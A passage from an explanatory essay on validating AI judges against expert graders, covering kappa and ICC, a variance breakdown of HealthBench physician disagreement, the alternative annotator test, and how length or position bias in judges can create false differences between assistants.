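This judge ranks the answers perfectly, but it is badly wrong about whether an answer reaches a 4 until someone adds the missing point to its scores. The table also shows that quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes a constant offset, so it is not identical to the consistency ICC, contrary to Hallgren's tutorial. With many items, it approaches the ICC for absolute agreement.

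All of these chance-corrected measures depend on how varied the items are. Hallgren imagines the same raters scoring therapists' empathy at an ordinary clinic, then at one where every therapist is highly trained and nearly every score is a 4 or 5. The ICC is lower at the second clinic, even if the raters' errors are the same size, because the therapists differ less. Kappa falls similarly when nearly every answer passes.

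### Labels such as "substantial"

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The most common scale, on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch wanted benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

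The judge in the 200-answer example gets a different label on other scales. Its kappa of 0.61 is "good" on Altman's scale, which *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints next to Landis and Koch's, but only "moderate" on McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out. According to Hallgren, Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to discount conclusions from anything below 0.67.

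With 200 answers, the figure is also imprecise. The approximate standard error in McHugh's guide to kappa for health researchers gives a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.73 in this example. That range includes both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

McHugh also questions the chance correction because it assumes that raters guess independently on every item, which trained people rarely do. McHugh advises reporting both statistics and says that percent agreement may be enough where guessing is unlikely. Relying on percent agreement alone is risky when one verdict dominates. If experts pass 95% of the items, a judge that always answers "pass" reaches 95% agreement without guessing, yet it catches none of the failures.

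A single agreement figure for a whole rubric can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three model judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas averaged 0.66 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. The average alone would not show an evaluator which criterion to fix.

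### Noise, leniency and case-specific disagreement

Even a kappa for each criterion does not show why raters disagree. Suppose two physicians grade the same 100 answers and disagree on 20. Their percent agreement is 80% whatever the cause. If one physician passed all 20, she is more lenient. If each passed ten, and they would split the same way if they regraded the answers next week, they hold different views about particular answers. If next week's disagreements would fall on other answers, the cause is random noise, such as inattention or a close call that could go either way.

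Statisticians separate these causes by treating each score as a sum. In a model that Hallgren describes, rater $j$'s score for item $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how good the item is, $b_j$ is the rater's leniency, $(ab)_{ij}$ is that rater's particular reaction to that item, and $e_{ij}$ is random noise. The variance of each term is a variance component, and together they add up to the total variance of the scores.

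Leniency is easy to detect when raters grade the same items, because their averages differ. In Landis and Koch's data, one neurologist classed 84 of 149 patients as certain cases of multiple sclerosis, and the other classed only 44. Separating noise from stable case-specific disagreement is harder, because the same person has to grade the same item twice. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this by showing each annotator five questions again, though five are too few for a precise estimate.

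A rater who repeats every verdict has little noise but may still be biased. Norman and colleagues' Qwen 3 8B judge gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95. Yet when it saw every pair in both orders, it favored the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

### Why HealthBench's physicians disagreed

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) applied this approach to 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. The grades covered 29,511 cases, each a single response graded on one of the 34 consensus criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. For two physicians with that pass rate, this disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

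They then divided the variance of the "met" and "not met" labels into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician share reflects differences in leniency between physicians. The criterion share reflects the fact that responses meet some criteria more often than others, which is not disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as case-specific disagreement plus noise, but their model has no term for the case. The residual therefore also includes differences between good and bad responses, and it would be large even if the physicians never disagreed.

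The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Nearly all the cases had two graders, whose yes/no grades differed 22.5% of the time. The variance within cases is about half that rate, or 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance. Leniency accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that 62%, while case-specific disagreement and noise together still account for far more, about 60 points. The other 22 points of the residual are differences between responses.

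Borgohain and Mariathas also modeled physician disagreement directly to find out what causes it. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. HealthBench's theme and category labels did not reduce the unexplained variation. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a reliable difference. A model given a numerical representation of each case's full text predicted disagreement no better than chance.

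The quality of the response had a clearer effect. Disagreement followed an inverted U, with physicians splitting most often on middling responses. The disagreement rate was 1.9% where more than 94% of verdicts were "met" and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the analysis measured quality by the physicians' own pass rate, and a response that everyone passes has no disagreement. In a version of the analysis meant to remove this overlap, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement instead of 8.3%. The evidence that physicians agree on clearly bad responses is weaker than the evidence for good ones, because the lowest group includes everything below a 50% pass rate and the claim therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

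The most useful result concerns uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged HealthBench's conversations according to whether they involved uncertainty that more information could resolve, such as a missing detail or an ambiguous question, or only real medical ambiguity. These tags covered 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
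| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when information was missing, while medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for ambiguity runs from 18% lower odds to 25% higher, so a small effect is still possible. The lack of a detectable effect is surprising because one would expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. They may agree that a question is open, and so agree that a good response should say so. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups in HealthBench, at 19.2%.

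### What would reduce the disagreement

Removing harsh or lenient raters would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points.

Leniency matters much more for a pass rate than for individual verdicts. The square root of 0.0043 is 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate is about 6.6 points above or below the average. If one physician graded all 200 of the company's answers, her leniency would typically shift the pass rate by that much, while the residual variation would shift it by only about 2.7 points. Having her grade more answers would reduce the residual error but not the error from leniency. If ten physicians graded 20 answers each, the typical error from leniency would fall to about 2 points. The company should therefore spread the grading across several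 experts, even though replacing any one of them would hardly change how often they disagree.

Rewording criteria also looks unpromising. Criteria that called for value judgments produced more disagreement, but the wording and length measures together explained only 1.2% of the variation. However, all 34 criteria in the study came from the same process, and the comparison detects only differences between them. It would miss a fault that most of them shared, such as vague words like "promptly", so the data cannot show how much agreement would improve if someone rewrote all 34.

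Supplying missing context is the best-supported way to reduce disagreement. If cases with missing information had the same 13.2% disagreement as cases with no uncertainty, disagreement across all tagged cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, a cut of nearly a third. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement and conclude that most of it would remain, but a small share of explained variation can still allow a worthwhile improvement.

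That estimate assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement, which an observational analysis can't establish. Conversations that lack details may also concern harder problems or involve criteria that are harder to grade. To test the remedy, researchers could write two versions of the same conversation, with and without the missing details, and randomly assign physicians to grade responses to one or the other.

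Adding details to a conversation can also change what the evaluation measures. A good assistant should notice that a user has not mentioned a pregnancy or a current medication, and ask. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement in HealthBench, at 30%, but they no longer test anything if the user supplies everything at the start. For these cases, it would be better to leave the conversation unchanged and tell the graders which missing facts a good response should ask about.

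The data also can't show how much disagreement is random, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, no change to the criteria or the context would remove that part of the disagreement, though averaging more grades per case would reduce its effect. If each physician's verdicts were stable, more grades would mainly give a more accurate estimate of how physicians' opinions are divided. Borgohain and Mariathas make repeat grading their highest priority for future work.

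## Whether agreement with experts justifies relying on a judge

Experts disagree with one another, so no judge can agree with all of them. Evaluators therefore often compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. If the two are about equal, the evaluators conclude that the judge has reached the human ceiling and that its scores can replace the experts'.

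Calling the rate at which experts agree with each other a "ceiling" is misleading, because a judge can agree with the experts more often than that. Suppose three experts are each right on 80% of yes/no verdicts and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the verdicts. A judge that was always right would agree with each expert on 80%. A judge that agrees with each expert on 68% is probably about as accurate as one of them.

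If an AI judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, that would justify replacing them only under three conditions. One more expert would have to be good enough for the job. The evaluator would have to measure both kinds of agreement on the same answers and against comparable references. The judge's mistakes would also have to resemble an expert's. A grader who makes random mistakes and one who favors long answers can have the same error rate, but the second can make a worse assistant look better if its answers are longer.

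### How judges compare with physicians

HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader scored 0.709 on macro-F1 against physicians' grades in 2025. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, reports that physicians average 0.672 when each is compared with the others who graded the same response, and that Gemma-4-31B, a newer and fairly small model, scored 0.698. By this measure, both models agree with physicians slightly better than physicians agree with one another. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) still used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, for consistency with earlier work, but used GPT-5.4 for a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional.

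Physicians' agreement with each other is a low standard, though. The grades that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed imply that when one physician marks a criterion as not met, a second agrees only about half the time. A judge can match that rate and still miss many of the failures an evaluator wants to find.

The comparison also depends on the sample. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, includes a check of model graders on 52 of the original English conversations. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 that physicians scored against one another. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between physicians on the ClinConsensus benchmark ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers. Their GPT-5.1 judge scored between 0.738 and 0.779, higher than the physicians on some models' answers and lower on others.

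Even on a single sample, whether a judge appears to match experts can depend on which human score it is compared with. For the Japanese benchmark, two physicians graded each response and reviewers settled the disagreements. The physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, which they had helped to make. A judge that scored 0.80 against the final labels would look better than a physician if compared with the first score, but worse if compared with either of the other two.

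Averaging human ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on questions about daily life in India. On one criterion, the judges' correlation with a single rater averaged 0.418, below the 0.474 between two raters. Their correlation with the mean of all three raters was 0.519, which made them seem to outperform people. The mean is easier to match because averaging removes some of the raters' random error. A fair comparison would hold out one rater and score both that rater and the judge against the remaining raters.

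### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of matched comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three human raters and a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and for yes/no verdicts it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as she did, and the share who gave the same verdict as the judge.
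2. Count how often the judge matched the others at least as well as she did. Divide by the number of items to get $\rho^{\text{judge}}$. Do the same with the roles reversed to get $\rho^{\text{rater}}$. Ties count for both.
3. Choose a margin $\varepsilon$ and test whether $\rho^{\text{judge}} > \rho^{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$. The margin allows the judge to be somewhat worse than the rater because it is cheaper.
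4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three physicians grade 100 answers. On 81 of them, the judge and the first physician match the other two equally well. The first physician matches them better on 12 and the judge on 7, so $\rho^{\text{judge}}$ is 0.88 and $\rho^{\text{rater}}$ is 0.93. With a margin of 0.2, the judge clearly wins against her. With a margin of 0.1, it doesn't, because its lead after adding the margin is only 0.05, which could be luck (p ≈ 0.13). The result therefore depends on how much accuracy the evaluator will trade for lower cost, and the evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results.

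When Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of them, with some choice of prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from a larger trial of 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%, and in 95 with the best of five prompting methods for each model. The higher count overstates performance if the evaluator picks the prompt using the same items as the test. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

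Omar and colleagues used a new version of the test that does not require the same people to rate every item. They repeatedly draw a panel of human ratings for each item, replace one rating with the judge's, and compare agreement in the human and mixed panels using Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the test requires evidence that the mixed panel's alpha is above 0.56. The method still needs at least three ratings per item, so it can't be used on most of HealthBench's grades.

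Both tests are better evidence than two similar percentages, because they compare the judge and the people on equal terms and account for chance. But they show only that a judge can replace one rater on a panel, and companies usually want it to replace the whole panel. When several physicians share the work, most of their individual leniency or harshness cancels out, but a single judge that is as good as a typical physician applies its own leniency or harshness to every answer.

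### Accepting a judge for a benchmark

Some benchmark developers set their own rule for accepting a judge. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had three senior physicians and a model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, grade the same 1,296 criteria. They would accept the judge if its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' mean.

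The judge scored 0.930 against the majority vote of the three physicians. Each physician was scored against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed, and the average was 0.904. The references differ, but each amounts to a majority of three physicians, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

The second condition is weak because it is easier to meet with less data. Suppose a judge scores 0.86, below the lower quartile. On a small sample, its interval might run from 0.80 to 0.92, which includes the physicians' mean, so the judge passes. A larger sample might narrow the interval to 0.84 to 0.88, and the same judge would fail. Omar and colleagues reverse the burden of proof, so a judge cannot pass merely because the evaluator has too little data to find a difference.

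The overall score also does not show the one area where the judge did worse than the physicians. On criteria about critical errors, such as altering a patient's reported values, the judge scored 0.906 and the physicians averaged 0.930. The sample is too small to show that this difference is real, but these criteria matter most because an answer with any such error loses all its points.

A more serious gap is that all the answers in this check came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benchmark ranks ten systems, and the check cannot show whether the judge grades some of them more leniently than others.

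It also matters whose grades the judge has matched. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of prompting a model to grade open-ended work, using four expert-graded benchmarks on essays, biology and harmful requests. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric into one prompt, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline model graders. In a small pilot, its grades were at least as close to the experts' as those of human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Those human graders were not experts, so the result supports replacing only nonexpert graders. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check their model graders against domain experts before using them.

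Older evidence suggests that the distinction between expert and nonexpert raters matters. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that on graded scales, every model correlated better with nonexperts than with experts. They suggest that nonexperts may rely more on surface features, as models do, but call this speculative. The best model tested was GPT-4o, so the size of the gap is out of date.

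### Mistakes that favor one side

In the 200-answer example, the judge wrongly passes 18 answers and wrongly fails 14. Suppose 100 of the answers come from a brief version of the medical assistant and 100 from a detailed version. The experts pass 70 of each. If the judge's mistakes of both kinds are split evenly between the two versions, it passes 72 of each.

Now suppose the judge favors long answers. All 18 wrong passes go to the detailed version, and all 14 wrong fails go to the brief one:

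| | Experts pass | Judge passes, even mistakes | Judge passes, length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief version | 70 | 72 | 56 |
| Detailed version | 70 | 72 | 88 |
| Both | 140 | 144 | 144 |

In both cases, the judge agrees with the experts on 84% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61. But the biased judge's ratings show a 32-point difference between two equally good versions. The alternative annotator test wouldn't detect this bias either, because it doesn't take into account which version an answer came from.

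On a rating scale, a judge can be much closer to the experts and still mislead. For example, a judge might rank each version's answers exactly as the experts do but add 0.3 points to every answer from the detailed version. Suppose the experts' scores have the same average for both versions and a standard deviation of 1, and the company runs an ordinary significance test on the judge's scores for 200 answers from each version. Since the versions are equally good, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time.

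The first row of this table describes that judge. The others add random error to its scores and leave the 0.3-point bonus unchanged:

| Random error (standard deviation) | Agreement with experts (ICC) | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 27% |

The judge that agrees best with the experts is the most likely to produce a false finding. Random error lowers a judge's agreement with the experts, but it also makes the bonus harder for the test to detect. This does not make a noisy judge preferable, because the same error would also make real differences harder to detect.

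*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations that combined many kinds of bias and noise. With continuous scores, the false-positive rate kept rising as the correlation between judge and human scores increased. On five-point scales, the rate peaked at a weighted kappa or ICC of about 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. It returned to 5% only above 0.99.

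Rounding explains why the risk falls again near perfect agreement. If a judge makes almost no random errors and can give only whole points, a 0.3-point bonus disappears when it rounds its score. With some random error, a few scores land close to the halfway mark, and the bonus raises them to the next point. The risk is greatest when there is enough random error for the bias to change the rounded scores, but not so much that the test can't detect the bias.

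Yes/no verdicts behave differently because a judge can favor one version only by changing a pass to a fail or a fail to a pass, and each wrong verdict lowers its agreement. When two versions have equally many answers, the false gap between their pass rates can be at most twice the judge's error rate. In the 200-answer example, the error rate is 16%, so the 32-point gap is the largest possible. A higher kappa therefore reduces the risk, but in Arawjo's simulations a kappa of 0.81 still came with a false-positive rate of about 37%.

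These results depend on the bias affecting one version more than the other. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, the added amount cancels out when the evaluator compares two versions. In Arawjo's simulations without bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement. An evaluator cannot tell from the experts' agreement with the judge whether bias affects one version more than the other.

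Arawjo also produced a false finding with real data. Six models from different providers scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. In a standard test, the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for the same 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models overrated essays on one topic, "Being busy", by 0.15 points on average. Arawjo chose the four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that such errors happen but not how often.

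Bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example Arawjo constructed, a student building an AI tool for practicing job interviews tells it to write its feedback more plainly. The feedback improves by 1.5 points out of 25 but also gets shorter. Because the judge rewards length, it finds no difference, even though its ICC with human scores is 0.83.

### Position and length

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 judges. Since the raw figure leaves out ties, a claim of "85% agreement with humans" may apply only to the pairs where people had a clear preference.

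Like the Qwen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.988, but had position bias, favoring the answer in one position about 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. This bias arises when a judge compares two answers, so it is not a concern when the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric.

A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

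The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' choices and the difference in length between two answers. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal or detailed answers to the same medical cases, and found that scores rose by about 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every 1,000 additional characters.

The results from Norman and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues can both be right, because the first study used a single prompt to choose between two answers, while the second had a judge check answers against a list of things to include. A longer answer may include more of the listed items, in which case the judge is applying the rubric correctly and experts would award the same points. An evaluator who suspects the judge of favoring long answers can compare its errors on long and short ones. If the experts favor long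 answers too, the rubric may be at fault, and better agreement between judge and experts will not help.

### Agreement among models

Models that learned from similar data may share the same mistakes, so their agreement may not justify trusting their verdict when experts are scarce. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by comparing the average correlations between two models, between a model and a person, and between two people.

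| Criterion | Two models | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between two people. On task quality, the only criterion that raters could check against explicit requirements, that figure was 88%. This is consistent with the idea that models do better where answers can be verified, though one criterion is weak evidence for a general rule. The gap between model-model and model-human agreement was larger in a separate comparison of health answers, where kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people.

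Averaging more models helps less than one might expect. If $r_{MM}$ is the correlation between two models and $r_{MP}$ the correlation between a model and a person, the average of $n$ models has a correlation with a person of about

$$\frac{r_{MP}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(n-1)\,r_{MM}}{n}}}$$

For linguistic acceptability, this is 0.30 with five models and can never exceed 0.35, however many are added. The same formula gives 0.43 for the average of two people compared with a third. On these figures, two human raters would predict another person's rating better than any number of such models. Averaging removes the mistakes that differ between models but keeps those they share, which is also why combining six models did not protect Arawjo's essay study.

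### Which uses a level of agreement supports

In the 200-answer example, the judge correctly passes 90% of good answers and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is good, the judge's pass rate is

$$0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p$$

This judge can rank two assistants if its error rates are the same for both. A true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6 in the judge's scores, but the better assistant still comes out ahead, given enough answers. Moderate agreement is therefore enough for ranking, provided the evaluator checks the judge's error rates on each assistant separately, which requires expert grades on answers from every assistant. This check is needed even when the same judge grades every answer, because the judge may score one assistant's style higher.

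Estimating a pass rate is more demanding, because a shared error no longer cancels out. When 70% of answers are good, the judge passes 72%, which looks accurate. If the assistant improves until 95% are good, the judge passes only 87%. Unless agreement is perfect, the raw rate is not safe to publish as the experts' rate, so the evaluator needs to correct it statistically using a random sample of expert grades. Agreement then shows how much the judge adds to those grades. Arawjo recommends a kappa of at least about 0.6 for this purpose and considers a judge below about 0.4 not worth using.

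Decisions about single answers are the hardest to justify because errors can't average out across answers. Whether they are justified depends on how often each verdict is wrong and how serious the mistake is. A quarter of the answers this judge fails are good, which may be acceptable if a fail only leads to a second look. Its passes are a bigger problem for a medical assistant, because experts who reviewed only the 56 failed answers would find 42 of the 60 bad ones and miss the other 18.

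## Adjusting a judge to match expert ratings

A company whose judge makes mistakes can change the judge, or keep its verdicts and interpret them differently. In the 200-answer example, the experts passed 126 of the 144 answers the judge passed and 14 of the 56 it failed. The company could therefore read each "pass" as an 87.5% chance that the experts would pass the answer, and each "fail" as a 25% chance. Those values are right on average, but the 18 bad answers the judge passed get the same 87.5% as the 126 good ones, and only a different judge could tell them apart.

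### Revising the instructions

In the procedure of Goldfarb and colleagues, the work on the judge comes last. Senior experts first grade AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews, and a small group turns the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards without seeing one another's grades. If their Krippendorff's alpha is below 0.67, the senior experts look for ambiguous wording and revise it. After that the standards are fixed, and developers revise the judge in a loop:

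1. Run the judge on the expert-labeled items and measure its agreement on each standard.
2. Pick the standards with the lowest agreement and change how the judge handles them.
3. Run the judge again, and have a person read the record of its steps before interpreting the new scores.
4. Stop when agreement no longer improves, or when it reaches the level of agreement between experts.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) applied this procedure to AI answers about political news, with an AI coding agent proposing edits to the judge's instructions. One of its judges sorts every cited source into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags outlets under state control. The standards have to cover cases like the BBC, which is state-funded but gets no flag because it is editorially independent.

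The only before-and-after figures are for the experts. On about 230 sources, their alpha for source type rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 under the refined ones. On about 150 new sources, experts who had not helped develop the guidelines reached 0.83, so the guidelines also worked on sources that had not prompted the edits. For the judges, Wilde and colleagues give only final scores on items kept out of the revision:

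| Quality | Alpha between experts | Judge's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Without a score for each judge's first version, nobody can tell how much the revisions contributed.

Goldfarb and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own source graders from a short task description and unlabeled examples. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79, against 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' graders. But the experts had defined commercial and informal sources as bad, and the agents had to guess that definition. They did not guess it, so the gap doesn't show that the revision loop improves a judge that already has the definition.

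Revising only the judge keeps developers from changing the standards to fit what the model already does. But it also treats every disagreement as the judge's mistake. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the NewsBench judge had rated false and the experts had rated true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Revising the judge until it accepted such claims would raise its measured agreement with the experts but make it a worse fact-checker.

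In *TAG*, Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues (2026) automate more of the adjustment. Their judges check security rules that an AI writes for Microsoft Sentinel, a product that monitors companies' systems for attacks. An expert marks each rule as valid or not on qualities such as usefulness, and gives a reason. Each quality has its own judge, which votes three times on every rule. A second model then rewrites the criteria, using the judge's instructions, the cases where the majority vote differed from the expert's mark, and the expert's reasons.

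The second model's main task is to reduce wrong passes, even if that causes more wrong fails. A bad rule that passes goes to every customer, while the system can regenerate a good rule that fails. Melamed and colleagues do not report how well the judges agreed with the expert before or after this process.

They also tell the second model not to fit the instructions too closely to the cases it is given. Suppose five of the medical judge's 18 wrong passes concern children with a fever. The instruction "fail any answer about a feverish child that does not mention a rash" might fix all five and help with nothing else. "Pass only answers that name specific symptoms" is more likely to work on new answers. Either edit could also change how the judge rates answers that no expert has labeled, without anyone noticing.

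### Adding graded examples

Developers can also give the judge examples of answers that people have already graded. If they have more examples than fit comfortably in a prompt, a program can retrieve the most relevant ones for each new answer.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used an AI judge to score 90,000 chatbot replies for qualities such as harmfulness and empathy. Five people rated 36 replies, one for each combination of three chatbot personas, four topics and three conversation stages, and gave a short reason for each rating. For every new reply, the program retrieved three similar ones from the 36 and showed the judge all five people's ratings and reasons, including their disagreements.

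On four qualities, the judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.88 to 0.97. For how humanlike a reply seemed, the correlation was only 0.54, but the raters also disagreed most about this quality, with an alpha of 0.59. Reani and colleagues did not identify the raters as experts. They also did not test the judge without examples, so the examples may have contributed little to the high correlations.

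Giving a judge graded examples can improve its ranking of answers while making its scores less accurate. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) used 45,796 ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks, made by US workers with experience in the relevant occupation. The scale runs from 1 to 9, and 7 means that the answer is usable without edits. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored each answer separately, adding a graded example task raised its rank correlation with the workers from 0.11 to 0.14. But its scores went from 1.09 points too low on average to 2.01 points too low.

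The model also scored all the answers to a task together, with a prompt to calibrate its use of the scale against the example. The average error barely changed, from −1.61 to −1.58. The example contained only about five graded answers, which may be too few to show how often workers give each score.

Training the model on 36,649 of the ratings overcorrected for the problem. When the trained versions scored answers one at a time, they scored them about 1.2 points too high and accepted about 90% of them, while workers accepted 61%.

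### Choosing the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They allowed fractions on all of them, so a longer scale did not offer finer distinctions in principle. They then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average:

| Scale | Agreement (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
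|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale for four of the six benchmarks, on 0–10 for MT-Bench, and on 0–100 for a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The models may not be responsible for the weak result on 0–10, because agreement among the six male students also fell, from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. The choice of scale also mattered less than the choice of judge. On the 0–5 scale, individual models' agreement with the students ranged from 0.596 to 0.816. A developer without an existing rubric could reasonably choose 0–5, but Li and colleagues give little reason to convert a rubric that experts already use.

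### Mapping the judge's scores onto the experts' scale

Suppose the experts and the judge also rate the overall quality of 100 answers from 1 to 5. The experts give ten 1s, twenty 2s, forty 3s and thirty 4s. The judge is more generous, and the 40 answers to which it gives a 4 have an expert average of 3.1. The last three columns show what each judge score becomes under three common mappings:

| Judge's score | Answers | Experts' average | Straight line | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
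|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4 |

The straight line is $g(j) = a + bj$, where $j$ is the judge's score and $a$ and $b$ are chosen to minimize the sum of squared differences between $g(j)$ and the experts' ratings. It assumes that the judge's error changes by the same amount with each point on the scale. That assumption fails for answers the judge scored 3, which the line adjusts to 2.2 but the experts rated 1.7 on average. Because the line has only two numbers to estimate, it is the least likely of the three methods to overfit, that is, to fit chance patterns in the labeled answers that will not recur in new ones.

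Isotonic regression also minimizes squared differences, but it fits a series of steps and assumes only that the expert average never falls as the judge's score rises. In the example, the experts rated the judge's 2s slightly higher than its 3s. Isotonic regression treats this as noise and gives both groups their combined average of 1.8. It overfits when few answers share a score. On a 100-point scale, a step might depend on one or two answers, and the mapping would copy whatever was unusual about their ratings.

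Quantile matching ignores which expert rating belongs to which answer and lines up the two sets of scores by rank:

$$g(j) = F_E^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr)$$

Here $F_J(j)$ is the share of answers that the judge scored $j$ or lower, and $F_E^{-1}$ gives the expert score at or below which the same share of answers falls. The judge gave 4 or less to 70% of the answers and the experts gave 3 or less to 70%, so a judge score of 4 becomes a 3. The mapping assumes that the judge ranks the answers much as the experts do. If the judge ranked them at random, the mapped scores would still have the experts' distribution, so you couldn't detect the problem by looking at the distribution.

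Quantile matching is least reliable at the ends of the scale, where it depends on a few answers. The experts happened to give no 5s in this sample, so the adjusted judge can't give a 5 to any future answer.

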